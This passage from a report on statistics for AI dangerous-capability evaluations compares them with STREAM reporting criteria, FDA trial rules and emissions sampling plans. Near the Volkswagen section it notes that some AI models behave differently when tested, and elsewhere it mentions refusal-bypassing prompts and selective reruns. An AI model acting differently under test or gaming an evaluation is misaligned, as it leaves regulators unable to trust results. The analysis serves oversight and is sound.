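Readers can check a close decision only if the developer publishes enough detail. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They developed its 28 criteria with comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A report can get full credit, half credit or none on each criterion. Several of them bear directly on close cases:

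- the number of items in the test
- the scores that would show that a capability is present or absent, and whether the developer chose them before testing
- a confidence interval or other measure of uncertainty, and the number of runs
- the number of people behind any human baseline, and the uncertainty of their scores
- what evidence would overturn the conclusion, and any notable disagreement about it

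The biology tests for GPT-6 Astra do well on some of these. OpenAI gives the number of questions in each of the four tests for the High level, explains where the thresholds come from, and shows how much the refusals matter. It also says that further laboratory studies with people could change its verdict. But in the text on those four tests, OpenAI gives neither intervals nor the number of runs, and it treats the expert scores as exact. It does report 95% intervals in the same document for tests of whether attackers can use prompts to get around the model's refusals.

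STREAM's first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to hacking. OpenAI's statement of 7 August would get little credit under STREAM's criteria because it contains no scores. Sample sizes and intervals are rarely sensitive, but there can be good reasons to withhold other details of a dangerous test. STREAM lets the developer show the sensitive parts to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them.

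Trials with people need further criteria. McCaslin and colleagues say that tests like Anthropic's weapons-planning trial can be very informative, but less so if outsiders can't scrutinize the method.

STREAM is a standard for reporting, so a flawed test can satisfy it as long as the report describes the flaws. STREAM requires developers to state the score that would rule out a capability, but not whether the whole confidence interval must be below that score. In one of its sample answers, a result below 60% counts as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems, so a score of 58% would qualify regardless of the test's size.

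STREAM also asks developers to report the most relevant summary of the results, which it suggests will usually be the average and the highest score. The highest score is useful for danger thresholds because one very harmful answer can matter more than many harmless ones. But like the top score among many checkpoints, it rises with the number of runs. If a model's scores average 47% with a standard deviation of 8 points, the best of 10 runs will typically score about 59%, and the best of 100 about 67%. A framework that compares the highest score with a threshold therefore has to fix the number of runs.

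Even the model answer on uncertainty would mislead a regulator. It reports an average of 47.3% over ten full runs, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. Variation between runs would produce an interval of about that width, given the standard deviation of 8.2 points in a neighbouring example, so the interval describes how the model does on these particular questions. If the test had 48 right-or-wrong questions, and half the variance came from differences between them, the interval for all questions of the kind would be about 37% to 58%, even after ten runs. With a threshold of 55%, a regulator would clear the model using the reported interval, which lies below the threshold, but could not decide using the wider one, which includes it.

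## What does drug approval offer as a model?

Drug regulators have used statistics to decide close cases for decades, and AI evaluators can borrow much of their method. A company seeking approval has to prove its claim with a small, stated risk of error, using an analysis chosen before anyone sees the data. Regulators also have standard ways to check results early and to test whether one product is no worse than another. Drug approval offers the least guidance on rare harms, because regulators have no pass–fail test for those either.

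### The company has to prove its claim

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company (the *sponsor*) must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) "substantial evidence" that the drug works. A drug whose trial was inconclusive stays off the market, just like one that failed. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance from June, describes what this evidence should look like. The sponsor specifies the main analysis in advance, in enough detail for others to reproduce it. The null hypothesis is usually that the drug has no benefit, and the usual one-sided significance level is 2.5%, so a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing a trial.

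The benefit must be large enough to matter to patients as well as statistically significant, and a badly run trial, such as one that many participants dropped out of, may not count. The FDA may expect a stricter significance level when there was little reason to think the drug would work, and may accept a looser one when patients have a deadly disease and no other treatment. It wants sponsors to agree on the level beforehand.

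*Preregistration* means specifying the analysis in advance, ideally in a public register. It prevents the sponsor from trying several reasonable analyses and reporting the best one. In an example from Sun and colleagues, two tests for generic drugs each have an error rate of about 5%, but using the second whenever a drug fails the first raises the rate to 5.87%. The increase can be much larger when the results are less closely related. With three independent outcomes, each tested at 2.5%, a useless drug would have a 7.3% chance of succeeding on at least one.

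An AI developer would need to preregister the items, prompts, tools, number of runs and decision rule, as well as how it will count refusals and cheating. The tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol showed how much that last choice can matter. But registration doesn't guarantee that results will be published on time. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that sponsors took longer on average to post trial results than the one year allowed by law.

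### One trial or two

If a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial, it has a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two independent ones. Suppose one in ten drugs entering these trials works, and each trial has 90% power. Out of 1,000 drugs, a one-trial rule would approve 90 that work and about 22 that don't, so one approval in five would be a mistake. A two-trial rule would approve 81 that work and, on average, fewer than one that doesn't.

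The FDA long interpreted the law as generally requiring two trials. Since 1997, the law has explicitly allowed one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as trials of the same drug for a related disease. In February 2026, the FDA's then commissioner, Marty Makary, and a senior colleague, Vinay Prasad, announced in a medical journal that one trial would become the default. They argued that regulators now have other good ways to judge whether a drug works. BioSpace's *It's Official* (2026) quotes the regulatory consultant Steven Grossman, who objected that some drugs he had worked on did very well in their first study and less well in the second.

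Both officials have since left, and the current position is less clear. The June draft presents one trial plus confirmatory evidence as a routine option, but according to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026), it doesn't explicitly make this the default. The FDA plans to withdraw its 1998 guidance only once the new version is final. Approvals based on one trial are already common. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* cites a count in which 66% of the new drugs that the FDA's main drug centre approved in 2024 relied on a single trial.

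One larger trial can protect against chance errors as well as two trials do, with fewer patients. A single trial with a significance level of 1 in 1,600 needs about 1.6 times as many patients as an ordinary trial to match the two-trial rule, which needs twice as many. But a second trial can also reveal mistakes in the first. The FDA draft notes that identical trials can share the same flaw, so two trials with different designs may be more persuasive. Similarly, a second AI test with new items, different tools and preferably another team protects better against poor elicitation than doubling the size of the first test.

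### Using evidence from earlier trials

The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft from January, explains how sponsors can combine a new trial with earlier evidence. A trial typically succeeds if

Pr(d > a) > c

where d is the drug's true effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required probability. The sponsor can choose c so that a useless drug passes no more than 2.5% of the time. It can also take the probability at face value and ask whether, say, a 2% chance that the drug doesn't work is acceptable, or it can base c on the harm that each kind of mistake would do. In every case, the sponsor must specify its starting beliefs before the trial and justify them. Rebyota, a treatment to prevent repeated gut infections, won approval in 2022 with the support of an analysis that included data from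 an earlier trial.

Borrowing evidence from earlier AI models is riskier. Suppose a model scores 46% on 400 items, and the evaluator will clear it only if there is at least a 97.5% probability that its true rate is below 50%. If she treats all rates as equally plausible beforehand, that probability is about 95%, and the model isn't cleared. If she instead expects a rate of about 40%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, because earlier models were at that level, the probability rises to 99% and the model is cleared. But earlier models are poor evidence if the new model's rate has jumped suddenly, and detecting such jumps is one purpose of the test.

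The draft also allows *sceptical priors*, which make a claim of benefit harder to prove when similar drugs have failed. An AI evaluator could use one for a danger threshold. If she expected a rate of about 55%, the same score would give a probability of only 84%.

### Planned early looks

Drug trials can take years, so sponsors often plan *interim analyses*, which let them stop early if the drug clearly works. Checking five times at the usual two-sided 5% level would produce a false positive about 14% of the time, and half of those false positives would favour the drug. *Group-sequential* designs avoid this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. Unlike Wald's test or tests based on a bettor's wealth, they allow only a few scheduled checks.

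Two designs from the 1970s are still standard. Stuart Pocock's design uses the same cut-off at every look, while the one by Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming starts very strict and relaxes as the data accumulate. The table shows both for a 1,000-item AI test with a 50% danger threshold, five equally spaced looks and a total false-clearance risk of 2.5%. The cut-offs are in standard errors below the threshold, and the percentages are the highest scores at which the model is cleared.

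| Items so far | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Total risk used under error spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.41 (41.5%) | 4.56 (33.9%) | 0.00005% |
| 400 | 2.41 (44.0%) | 3.23 (41.9%) | 0.04% |
| 600 | 2.41 (45.1%) | 2.63 (44.6%) | 0.38% |
| 800 | 2.41 (45.7%) | 2.28 (46.0%) | 1.22% |
| 1,000 | 2.41 (46.2%) | 2.04 (46.8%) | 2.5% |

With a single look after 1,000 items, the highest passing score would be 46.9%, so the O'Brien–Fleming design's final cutoff is almost the same. To reach 90% power, it needs a maximum test size about 3% larger than a single-look test, compared with 21% for Pocock. Pocock's design tends to finish sooner when the model's true rate is well below the threshold. If the true rate is 40%, Pocock's design would clear the model after the first 200 items about two-thirds of the time, compared with only 4% for O'Brien–Fleming.

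The last column shows *error spending*, a more flexible method that Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced in 1983. The evaluator decides in advance how much of the 2.5% risk she may have used by the time any given share of the data is in. She can change the number and timing of her looks, as long as she doesn't base the change on the results so far. The column uses a common formula that closely follows O'Brien and Fleming's design. If she looked only once before the end, after 500 items, she could use 0.15 percentage points of the 2.5% risk at that look and would need a score of about 43.4% or less to clear the model.

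The O'Brien–Fleming design seems the better choice for a danger threshold because it requires overwhelming evidence to clear a model early. The evaluator can accept weaker evidence for stopping early to require safeguards, since that can't increase false clearances.

### Showing that one product is no worse than another

Sometimes a sponsor only needs to show that a new drug isn't much worse than an existing one, for example because it would be unethical to give sick patients a placebo. Before such a *non-inferiority* trial, the sponsor chooses and justifies a *margin*, the largest acceptable loss of benefit. The null hypothesis is that the new drug is worse by at least that margin. Suppose the margin is 6 percentage points in the cure rate. If the confidence interval for the new drug's rate minus the old one's runs from −4 to +3 points, the new drug passes. It fails if the interval runs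 from −8 to +5, even though neither result shows a significant difference between the drugs.

The margin has to be smaller than the old drug's benefit, or a useless drug could pass. If earlier trials show that the old drug's cure rate is at least 12 percentage points higher than a placebo's, a sponsor might choose a margin of 6 points to preserve half of that benefit.

Generic drugs have to meet a two-sided version of this test, called *bioequivalence*. Volunteers take the generic and the original at different times, and researchers measure how much of the active substance reaches the blood. As Sun and colleagues explain, the standard rule is that the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two averages must lie entirely between 80% and 125%. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each limit. The limits are symmetrical as ratios, because 1 / 0.80 is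 1.25.

A generic with an estimated ratio of 105% and an interval of 97% to 114% would pass, while one with a ratio of 100% and an interval of 78% to 128% would fail because the study was too imprecise. A smaller study therefore makes it harder to pass, which is not the case under the looser reading of the EU's "similarly safe" rule.

Drug regulators widen the limits for some drugs whose absorption varies a lot between doses in the same person. AI regulators shouldn't copy this for models whose answers vary between runs, because evaluators can average out much of that variation with more runs.

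### Is a new model no more dangerous than an old one?

A developer could use a one-sided non-inferiority test to show that a new model is no more dangerous than a reference model. Both models answer the same items, and the new model passes if the upper confidence bound on its score minus the reference model's is below the margin. If the models are equally capable, the number of items required is about

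n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × D / margin²

where D is the share of items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The two constants correspond to a one-sided error of 5% and 90% power.

| Items answered differently | 5-point margin | 2-point margin | 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 340 | 2,140 | 8,560 |
| 20% | 690 | 4,280 | 17,130 |
| 40% | 1,370 | 8,560 | 34,260 |

At the 2.5% level usual for drugs, these numbers would be about 23% higher. A 20% disagreement rate is realistic for two equally capable models. Even two runs of the same model would disagree on 25% of the items if the model averages 50% and half the variance comes from differences between attempts at the same item.

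With 690 items, a 5-point margin and two models that disagree on 20% of the items, the new model passes if it scores no more than about 2.2 points above the reference model. An equally capable model would pass 90% of the time, one that is 2 points more capable 55% of the time, and one that is 5 points more capable 5% of the time. A developer should therefore report a pass as meaning "less than 5 points more dangerous".

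The margin also has to be smaller than the gap between the reference model's true rate and the danger threshold. Suppose the reference model scored 42% on the 690 items and the threshold is 50%. The observed gap is 8 points, but the model's true rate could be as high as about 45%, the upper 95% bound, which would leave a gap of only about 5 points. A 5-point margin would use up all of it.

The FDA draft describes another weakness of these trials. If two drugs have similar results, either both worked in that trial or neither did. Similarly, two AI models may get similar scores because the evaluator's tools were too poor to bring out the new model's extra ability. An evaluator can check for this by also testing a model known to be more capable than the reference. If those two also get similar scores, the test isn't good evidence that the new model is no more dangerous than the reference.

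### An FDA for AI

Several proposals would regulate AI in a similar way to drugs. *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), by the lawyer Andrew Tutt, called for a federal agency to approve certain algorithms before sale. In 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a US Senate hearing that AI needed a safety review like the FDA's before widespread release. That December, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, recommended in *Safe before sale* that developers of the most advanced models should have to prove to a regulator that their models are safe.

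Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they argue that a simple copy of drug approval would fit advanced AI badly because the product is hard to define, the possible harms are deeply uncertain, and many parties build and adapt each system. But they see a possible role for approval as testing methods improve.

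These objections mostly concern a licensing agency, and a regulator could adopt the statistical methods without one. But the methods don't transfer perfectly to AI evaluation either.

In most drug trials, the null hypothesis is that the drug has no effect, which the sponsor wants to disprove. In a danger test, the developer wants to find no dangerous capability, so the null hypothesis has to be that the model is dangerous, as it is under proof of safety. Poor-quality testing usually hurts a drug's sponsor by making the benefit harder to prove, but it can help an AI developer by making a dangerous model look safe.

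AI developers also have more control over the test than drug sponsors do. Sponsors run their own trials too, and have a lot to gain from approval, but the FDA encourages them to discuss the design with it early and expects them to keep interim results confidential and, where possible, to hide which patients are getting the drug. An AI developer can usually see every result as it arrives and adjust the prompts or the model.

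Models also change much faster than drugs. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that existing standards for clinical trials of AI assume that the product stays the same. The FDA sometimes approves a new dose or form of a drug based on the original trials, if the body absorbs and processes it similarly. AI evaluators have no comparable way to measure whether old results still apply. Sun and colleagues cite a hypothesis-testing AI agent whose false-positive rate on one benchmark rose from 8% to 78% when its developers replaced one Claude model with another.

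Like the items in an AI test, the patients in a drug trial aren't a random sample. They come from a population that already exists, whereas someone has to write the items, but they volunteer at hospitals that the sponsor chose. Random assignment makes the comparison between two groups of patients fair, but doesn't guarantee that the result applies to everyone who will take the drug. The FDA may therefore recommend a second trial if the first left out important parts of the population, such as older patients. An AI regulator could similarly ask another team to write new items for parts of the capability that the first test missed.

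Drug approval is least useful as a model for rare harms. Under the international guideline ICH E1, about 1,500 people should generally have taken a drug meant for long-term use before it is approved. If none of them has a particular side effect, it could still affect up to 1 in 500 patients, at 95% confidence. Regulators therefore weigh the benefits against the known risks and the remaining uncertainty, and may require further safety studies once the drug is on sale. That approach is reasonable when a side effect harms one patient at a time and the regulator can withdraw the drug. But a single misuse of an AI model could harm thousands of people before anyone notices the danger.

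## What does vehicle emissions testing offer as a model?

Vehicle emissions rules show that a law can specify how often its test will give the wrong result, which no AI law yet does. Regulators also keep testing cars after they go on sale, and have reduced the allowance for measurement error as instruments improved. The error rates are a poor model for AI, because the published sampling plans usually pass a car design even if 40% of the cars exceed the limit. Testing more cars in the laboratory would not have caught Volkswagen, whose diesel cars detected the test and emitted less during it.

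### Three stages of testing

A car design in Europe goes through three stages of testing. The first is *type approval*, before the car goes on sale. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1151* (2017), the manufacturer must show that the design meets the limits in a set of prescribed tests, including one on the road. The approval covers only cars that share every feature with a "non-negligible influence" on exhaust emissions, such as the type of catalyst.

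The second stage, *conformity of production*, checks whether new cars match the approved design. The third, *in-service conformity*, checks cars that people have been driving. Under the UN's Regulation 83, a car qualifies for the in-service check once it is six months old and has covered 15,000 km, and stops qualifying at five years or 100,000 km, whichever comes first. Its owner must have maintained it properly, so that the manufacturer isn't blamed for the owner's neglect.

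### A plan that states its own error rates

Regulation 83 also contains a sequential plan for the third stage, with a minimum of three cars and a maximum of 20 (UNECE, 2021). The authority picks cars at random from a *family* of similar vehicles, tests them one at a time and counts how many exceed the limit for a pollutant. After each car, it compares the count with a pass number and a fail number, and tests another car if the count lies between them.

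| Cars tested | Family passes if failures are at most | Family fails if failures are at least | Failures so far, family A | Failures so far, family B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | Cannot fail yet | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | Cannot fail yet | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 (passes) | 5 |
| 7 | 2 | 6 | | 6 (fails) |
| 20 | 11 | 12 | | |

Family A passes after six cars are tested and two are over the limit, while Family B fails after seven are tested and six are over. At 20 cars, the pass and fail thresholds are consecutive numbers, so the test always ends in a pass or a fail. A family passes even if 11 of the 20 cars are over the limit.

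According to the regulation, a family in which 40% of cars exceed the limit should pass 95% of the time, which is a producer's risk of 5%. A family in which 75% exceed it should pass 15% of the time, which is a consumer's risk of 15%. Adding up every possible path through the full table gives pass rates of 94% and 11%, so the stated figures are roughly right. By the same calculation, a family in which half the cars exceed the limit passes 78% of the time.

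The plan can tolerate 40% of cars exceeding the limit because air quality depends on the cars' total emissions, and a car slightly over the limit does little harm if others are under it. If emissions were spread evenly around the limit, half the cars would exceed it, so the plan in effect tests whether the typical car is below the limit. To catch cars far above the limit, a separate rule fails the family if more than one car emits over 1.5 times the limit from the same cause.

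American rules use the same figure. *Appendix XI to Part 86* of the Code of Federal Regulations lists the plans for auditing new cars under the heading "40% AQL" (acceptable quality level). A version that sells at least 500 cars a year can pass after as few as five cars are tested, if none fail, or fail after as few as six, if all of them fail. The audit ends after at most 60 cars, and the version still passes if up to 32 of those 60 have failed.

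Plans of this kind derive from ones the US Army and Navy used in the Second World War. Göb and colleagues point out that they were meant to sort good batches from bad, never to measure quality. A pass can therefore reveal very little about the share of cars over the limit. Under the UN plan, three cars within the limit are enough to pass, but that result rules out only failure rates above 63% at 95% confidence.

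### Using the size of each result

The UN plan for new cars uses the measured emissions instead of only counting failures. After each car, the authority calculates

total = Σ ln( limit / emissionsᵢ ) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of emissions across production. A car below the limit raises the total and a car above it lowers the total. The family passes if the total is above a pass number and fails if it is below a fail number. After n cars, the published numbers work out as

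pass number = 3.525 − 0.066n

fail number = −4.526 − 0.066n

These are the boundaries of Wald's test for distinguishing a family with 40% of cars over the limit from one with 65%, at the stated risks of 5% and 10%.

Suppose the limit is 80 mg of nitrogen oxides per kilometre and s is 0.25. If the first three cars emit 60, 62 and 65 mg, the total is 3.00, which is below the pass number of 3.33 for three cars. A fourth car at 70 mg raises the total to 3.53. The pass number for four cars is 3.26, so the family passes. If every car emitted 100 mg, the family would fail after the sixth. The test uses at most 32 cars, at which point the pass and fail numbers are both −2.11.

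The stated risks are accurate only if the logarithms follow a bell curve, the kind of assumption that Osan found unreliable in similar rules. But the formulas are public, so other people can check them. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to correct the recursive formula*, the carmakers' association OICA proposed at a meeting to correct the version of this test for manufacturers without a reliable figure for s. The EU said at the meeting that it wasn't affected, because it judges production tests differently.

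### Europe's newer in-service plan

The EU has also replaced the UN plan for cars in use. A September 2022 draft of the change, the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Regulation amending Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1151* (2022), limits the sample to ten cars and includes a chart with the verdict for every possible combination of cars tested and failures. No failures in three cars is a pass, three failures in three is a fail, and five failures in ten is a pass. The Commission adopted the amendment in February 2023, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

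The method does not give the risks beside the chart, but anyone can calculate them. The table assumes that no car is far above the limit.

| Share of cars over the limit | Chance of passing, UN plan | Chance of passing, EU draft |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Over 99% | 97% |
| 40% | 94% | 75% |
| 50% | 78% | 55% |
| 75% | 11% | 9% |

The EU plan is stricter throughout, although its largest sample is half the size. It is also tougher on extreme results, failing the whole sample if one car is at 2.5 times the limit or two are at 1.3 times. An AI regulator could adopt a similar rule, so that one response containing complete weapon instructions would fail a model regardless of its average score.

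Several of the draft's other rules make it hard to select favourable results. A tester must notify the authority before the first test and report every test, including invalid ones. Results are counted in the order the tests took place, and each tester can contribute to only one open sample for a given family and type of test. Under the same rules, an AI developer couldn't run an evaluation three times and submit only the lowest score.

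Independent laboratories and other countries' authorities can also test cars, and each may start its own sample. If five of them tested a family in which 40% of cars exceed the limit, the chance that at least one sample would fail is about 76%. Each sample is another chance to fail, which is also why repeated checks during AI training produce more false alarms.

After a sample fails, the authority has up to 60 working days to investigate before any penalty, and the manufacturer can try to prove that the cars comply. If it can't, it has to propose a remedy and repair at least 90% of the affected cars within two years. The authority can withdraw the approval if the manufacturer doesn't produce an acceptable plan.

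### A margin for portable instruments

On-road emissions tests use portable instruments, which are less precise than laboratory ones. The EU allows for this by multiplying the legal limit by a *conformity factor*. The Euro 6 limit for nitrogen oxides from diesel cars is 80 mg/km.

| Conformity factor | Applied to new types from | Highest on-road result allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | September 2017 | 168 mg/km |
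| 1.43 | January 2020 | 114 mg/km |
| 1.10 | September 2023 | 88 mg/km |

The first factor was temporary. It allowed for instrument error and gave manufacturers time to improve their cars. The Commission had planned to replace it with 1.5, but lowered that to 1.43 before it took effect. Dornoff (2022), in *Euro 6e*, reports that the cut to 1.10 followed an extensive study of portable emissions measurement systems (PEMS) by the Commission's research centre. The factor for the number of particles fell from 1.5 to 1.34 at the same time, and the EU renamed both factors "PEMS margins".

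A factor above 1 is a guard band that favours the manufacturer. The equivalent for a 50% danger threshold would be to require safeguards only for models that score above 55%. On a test of 400 items, that is slightly more lenient than requiring proof of danger. The allowance is easier to defend for cars because they must also meet the unmultiplied limit in the laboratory, whereas an AI model seldom faces a second, more precise test.

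The 2022 amendment also introduced a less defensible allowance. On-road tests have to take place within certain conditions, such as a range of temperatures, and a test outside them used to be invalid. Dornoff explains that such a test now counts if the car stays within the emission limits. If the car exceeds the limits, the test is invalid and has to be repeated, so the car gets another chance. If a quarter of tests broke the conditions, and a repeat were as likely to pass as any other test, a true failure rate of 40% would be measured as 33%. An AI evaluator would introduce the same bias by rerunning an agent after a server fault only when she didn't like the result.

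### Three cities go to court

Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors of 2.1 and 1.5 in 2016, and the EU's General Court annulled them in December 2018. The European Parliament and the member states had set the limit of 80 mg/km, and the Commission had power only over the details of testing. The court held that the Commission had changed the limit by letting cars exceed it by so much.

Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. In January 2022 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set the judgment aside and dismissed the cases as inadmissible. A city can challenge such a regulation only if it concerns the city directly, and the court found that this one didn't, because cities remained free to restrict polluting traffic. The court therefore never decided whether the Commission had the power to set factors of that size.

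Dornoff describes the cut to 1.10 as a consequence of the 2018 judgment. The judgment may well have prompted the revision, but it was no longer in force when member states approved the new factor in July 2022.

The dispute matters for AI because a large enough margin has the same effect as a different threshold. Under the EU's code of practice for AI, developers choose both their risk tiers and the "appropriate" safety margin. Even if a regulator fixed the tiers, developers could move the effective threshold by changing the margin. Whoever has the authority to set the threshold should therefore also set the margin, or at least the tolerated risk from which evaluators calculate it.

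### Why a larger sample would not have caught Volkswagen

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements of three diesel cars on American roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group where Dornoff works, had commissioned the study. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, met the US limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times.

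In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing a *defeat device*, software that detected the official test from signals such as steering wheel position and how long the engine had been running. The emission controls worked fully during the test and much less well the rest of the time. Volkswagen admitted this and said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

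These cars would have passed every sampling plan described above if the authority had tested them only in the laboratory. If an inspector had tested 299 of them there and all had passed, she could have correctly concluded, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of the cars would fail the laboratory test, but she would have learned nothing about their emissions on the road.

The university's researchers needed only two Volkswagens and a portable instrument to find the excess emissions, because an error of 40% hardly matters when a car emits 15 times the limit. For AI evaluators with a limited budget, a few realistic trials can likewise reveal a large problem that thousands of standard test items miss. Some AI models also behave differently when being tested.

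EU regulators already knew that laboratory tests could mislead. Four years before the scandal, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 582/2011* (2011) required in-service tests of heavy vehicles on the road, with their normal loads and driving patterns. On-road tests became part of type approval for cars in 2017. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024), which sets the next standards, Euro 7, bans devices and strategies that make a non-compliant vehicle appear compliant, and requires sensors that monitor a car's emissions continuously.

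### How far the comparison with AI holds

Writers on AI safety sometimes cite the Volkswagen case as a warning about models that recognise tests. The sampling plans seem to have attracted much less interest, and none of the AI laws, company frameworks or official guides discussed earlier contains one.

Emissions inspectors have to sample cars because cars of the same design differ in small faults, wear and how people drive them. Copies of an AI model are identical, but results vary with the test items and between repeated runs, so an AI regulator would apply a sequential plan to items drawn from a defined pool. The regulator would still need something like conformity of production, because a developer can change a model's tools, instructions or filters after the test. The regulator could borrow from the EU's definition of a vehicle type by listing the features that have a non-negligible influence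 on the result and requiring a new test when one of them changes.

Emissions testing's tolerance for failures doesn't carry over to danger thresholds. Emissions add up across a fleet, so clean cars can make up for dirty ones, but a thousand harmless answers don't make up for one that helps somebody build a weapon. The emissions plans can also use small samples because they only need to distinguish very different families, such as those with 40% and 75% of cars over the limit. Distinguishing a 45% success rate from a 50% one takes hundreds of items.

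An emissions limit also applies to the pollutant itself, whereas an AI score is only indirect evidence of what someone could do with the model. A laboratory drive is only indirect evidence of emissions on the road too, but when people doubted the laboratory results, they could measure the same gas outside the laboratory. Nobody can safely do the same for a biology score, because that would mean watching people try to make a weapon.

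The error of a portable emissions instrument is also easier to measure than that of an AI evaluation. Engineers can run the instrument alongside a laboratory one on the same car and compare the readings. AI evaluators can calculate sampling error, but they have no reference instrument to measure how much of a model's ability poor elicitation missed. The nearest substitute would be to have experts spend much longer testing a few models and record how far the scores rise. A regulator could base the margin on those results and reduce it as the routine test improved.

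In-service checks are the part of vehicle emissions testing that applies best to AI. An independent tester can buy access to a model as an ordinary customer and compare its behaviour with the developer's published results, much as laboratories borrow cars from their owners to test them. After a failed check, a developer can change or withdraw a model on its own servers within hours, while carmakers have two years to repair most of the affected cars. The developer can't change or withdraw copies of the model once people have downloaded its weights.

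## When is sampling error the smaller problem?

A confidence interval allows only for chance, so it can be narrow and still centre on the wrong value. This is a serious objection to relying on the methods described so far. On tests with more than a few hundred items, the larger errors usually come from faulty items, poor elicitation or the software around the model. Even a perfect score would be only indirect evidence of real harm. Statistical methods can't remove these errors, but they can measure some of them, and a wider guard band can allow for part of the rest.

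### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Its scores depend on how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two *harnesses*, the programs that run a model through a test. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

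| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |

The best-known pair of scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, comes from different effort settings, but the gap between the harnesses is at least 36 points at every setting. With any threshold between 63% and 96%, the model would pass with one harness and fail with the other, whatever the effort setting. By comparison, the standard error on 100 independent right-or-wrong items is at most about 5 points.

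News reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that TNW's launch coverage did the same, and points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, which Astra's did not. When both models use the Standard harness, the gap is 55 points instead of 92.

The Standard harness is useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter is more relevant for a danger threshold, because an attacker could use the same features. ARC Prize now reports both results, clearly labelled.

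### How much ability a test can miss

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's score and what it would score with the best available prompts, tools and fine-tuning. Nobody knows its full size, but evaluators can measure part of it by improving the set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one such test. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the same conclusion.

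Technical failures can hide ability too. When the research institute Epoch AI tested Grok 4 in July 2025, network errors and timeouts affected 8 of 48 problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Such problems generally counted as wrong. Grok solved one problem, for a score of 2% with a standard error of 2 points. If it had solved the eight affected problems as well, it would have scored 19%.

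The EU's code of practice requires state-of-the-art elicitation, but it is often difficult to tell how hard a developer tried. When the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers with the code, it found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported elicitation methods. It wrote "Not Mentioned" for the other five, though they may still have tried.

Outside evaluators also have limited access and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that this makes them more likely to miss dangerous capabilities. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators who can only use the public version of a model may also face safety filters that hide what it can do and usage limits that keep their samples small.

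### Faulty items

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 coding tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks. For example, some tests required a function name that wasn't given in the task, and others checked for features that weren't requested.

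The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. It doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because models are especially likely to fail faulty tasks. A model that solved every task correctly but failed the tests on those 82 would score about 84%, with a standard error of only 1.7 points.

Leaked solutions raise the score instead. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and the company took this as a sign that the model had seen relevant material in training. Since the two errors change the score in opposite directions, an evaluator can't correct the total without estimating both.

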